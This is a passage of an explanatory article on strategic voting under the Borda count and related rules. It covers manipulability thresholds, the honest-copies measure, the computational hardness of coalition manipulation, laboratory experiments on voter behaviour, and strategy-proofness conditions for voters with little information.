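| Instant runoff | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Baldwin and Nanson | (m − 2)/(4m − 5) | 14% | 20% | 23% |
| Black | 1/4 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Plurality | (m − 2)/(3m − 2) | 14% | 23% | 29% |
| Borda | (m − 2)/(m + 1) | 25% | 50% | 73% |
| Anti-plurality | 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the 120-voter example, θ is 20 percent, which is above plurality's critical value and below Borda's. The model is very simple, but its ordering of these rules largely held up on rankings from Netflix film ratings and from 162 political elections. In the Netflix data, Borda was about as vulnerable as Black's rule with three candidates, but became increasingly more vulnerable than Black's rule as the number of candidates grew. Instant runoff could be manipulated in fewer than 12 percent of cases.

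This measure counts opportunities for manipulation by a coalition that knows every ballot, follows its plan perfectly and meets no resistance, so the percentages don't predict how often real voters would succeed.

### How many honest votes is a lie worth?

Berker and colleagues ask how many extra copies of a voter's honest ballot, cast by like-minded friends, would always get that voter a result at least as good as the best possible lie. Under Borda with m candidates, the answer is m − 2, regardless of the size of the electorate.

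Suppose a voter can get X elected by casting a false ballot, and let Y be any candidate the voter likes less than X. The false ballot gives X at most m − 1 points more than Y, while the voter's honest ballot gives X at least one point more. The honest ballot and m − 2 copies of it therefore give X a lead of at least m − 1 points over Y, as much as the false ballot could. With these copies added, no candidate the voter likes less than X can win.

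With three candidates, a voter who buries their second choice helps their favorite against that candidate as much as one more honest voter with the same preferences would. In the 100-voter example, seven BCA voters had to bury C to elect B. Seven additional honest BCA voters would also have elected B, with 116 points to 115 for C and 90 for A, and with no danger of electing A.

Under plurality, matching the effect of one dishonest vote can take honest copies of that voter's ballot equal to about half the electorate. Suppose ties go to A, 50 voters choose A, 50 choose B, and one last voter prefers C to B and B to A. If the last voter votes for B, B wins. Honest copies of that voter's ballot add only to C's total, so it takes 50 of them to defeat A. For instant runoff and Black's rule, the figure is n − 1, almost the whole electorate. Berker and colleagues also prove that no rule that treats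 voters equally and lets every candidate win can guarantee a figure below m − 2 for electorates of every size, so no such rule can do better than Borda on this measure.

This is consistent with Durand. A single lie has limited power under Borda, but many voters can benefit from lying, and the small effects add up. The comparison with honest votes also has little relevance to a real election unless a voter can find extra supporters more easily than extra information.

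### Can a coalition work out what to do?

Under Borda, a single voter who knows everyone else's ballot can easily calculate how to vote strategically. The voter puts the candidate they want to elect first and ranks the rest by their current scores, from lowest to highest. If that ballot doesn't elect the candidate, no other ballot from that voter will. The difficulty of calculating which ballots to cast is therefore a possible obstacle to manipulation only in other cases.

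Two voters acting together face a much harder problem. With ten candidates, each voter must distribute the scores 8, 7, 6 and so on down to 0 among the nine rivals, and each rival can take only so many points before overtaking the chosen candidate. The two voters must coordinate their ballots so that no rival gets too many points, and they can fill in the pair in over 130 billion ways. Computer scientists proved in 2011 that this problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case quickly as the number of candidates grows.

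NP-hardness concerns the most difficult cases, but a coalition only needs to solve its own. In *Complexity of and Algorithms for Borda Manipulation*, Davies, Katsirelos and colleagues tested algorithms on random elections with between 4 and 128 candidates. Berker and colleagues point out that complexity results don't rule out shortcuts that work well in practice. With three candidates there is little to calculate, since the BCA voters only have to decide how many of them should switch. Kiribati's members of parliament manipulated an election with eight candidates through a simple trade.

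### What voters do in a laboratory

Kube and Puppe (2008), in *(When and how) do voters try to manipulate?*, gave 144 people at the University of Bonn a chance to manipulate a Borda count for money. Each committee had three members, who gave 4, 3, 2 and 1 points to four options. The informed member knew the others' preferences, and in half of the experiment also saw their votes before choosing. Calling the options W, X, Y and Z, the preferences were:

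| Member | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | W | X | Y | Z |
| Uninformed 1 | X | W | Y | Z |
| Uninformed 2 | Y | X | W | Z |

If everyone votes sincerely, X wins with 10 points to 9 for W, 8 for Y and 3 for Z. The informed member can elect W by voting WZYX, which cuts X's score to 8. This raises the member's payoff from 9 to 14 units of experimental money. But W then leads X and Y by only one point, so if the first uninformed member unexpectedly swaps W and Y, Y wins and the informed member gets 3.

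The experiment used two sets of payoffs, one in which W paid everyone equally and one in which X did. When informed members knew only the others' preferences, 11 percent of their ballots under one set and 17 percent under the other would have elected W. When they also saw the actual votes, they took 50 and 52 percent of their opportunities to improve the result. The choice of payoffs made no significant difference, so a sense of fairness doesn't explain why members didn't vote strategically more often.

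Uncertainty about how others will vote can lead people to vote insincerely. Only 31 percent of informed members voted sincerely, compared with 75 percent of uninformed ones, but many of the insincere ballots were defensive. When they couldn't see the votes, 47 percent of informed members put X first, although it was only their second choice. X would have won anyway if the others had been sincere, but these members wanted to protect an acceptable result against surprises.

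A quarter of the uninformed members also voted insincerely. To check whether they were defending themselves against an informed colleague, Kube and Puppe ran a further experiment with 96 people in which nobody had inside information. Members in the same two roles voted sincerely 73 percent of the time, almost the same as before. Answers to a questionnaire suggest that some participants voted insincerely simply because they were in an experiment and wanted to do something.

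Kube and Puppe regard one half as an upper limit on manipulation in practice, because real elections are more complicated. That seems reasonable for isolated voters. But their subjects sat in private cubicles and had no party to tell them how to vote, so the experiment doesn't test the kind of organized trade that occurred in Kiribati.

In *Voting systems and strategic manipulation*, Bassi (2015) compared Borda with plurality and approval voting in the laboratory. Plurality voters were the most likely both to vote sincerely and to choose the ballot that served them best, while Borda voters were the least likely to do either. Many people apparently realize that an insincere Borda ballot might help them but can't work out which one would.

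### Voters with little information

Most voters know less than the informed members in Bonn. In 2021, Aziz and Lam considered voters who know nothing about the other ballots and can compare their own possible ballots only by the best and worst results each could produce. A lie is an "obvious" manipulation if it improves either the best or the worst case. With at least three voters and three candidates, Borda, Dowdall and plurality allow no obvious manipulation. However someone votes, the others may still elect that person's last choice, so lying can't improve the worst case.

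In *Worst-case Strategy-proofness*, Ikeda (2026) considers this test too weak because it passes rules that people manipulate easily. Voters often learn from polls that a candidate they dread is about to win. Ikeda's condition therefore requires that, whenever the other ballots lead to the worst result an honest voter can get, the voter could not get a better result by lying.

Voters can gain by misreporting their preferences under both Borda and Dowdall. Suppose two voters rank the candidates CBA, one ranks them BCA, and the last voter's sincere ranking is ABC. Under Dowdall, C wins with 2.83 points to 2.5 for B and 2 for A. If the last voter votes BAC instead, B wins with 3 points. Under Borda, the same switch turns a 5–5 tie between B and C into a win for B, which helps the last voter if C would have won the tie-break. Plurality can also be manipulated, except in one trivial case with two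 voters.

Anti-plurality passes if there are at least 2m − 1 voters and a fixed order breaks ties, because a voter who ranks a feared candidate last can do nothing more to stop that candidate. *Regret-free truth-telling voting rules* (Arribillaga, Bonifacio and Fernandez, 2023) reaches a similar result for voters who learn only who won. These voters regret an honest ballot if, given the winner, another ballot could have led to a better result for them and could not have led to a worse one. Borda, Dowdall and plurality can all cause this regret, while anti-plurality avoids it under mild conditions. However, anti-plurality does worst in Durand's test, because a coalition can divide its last places among its candidate's rivals so that none of them wins.
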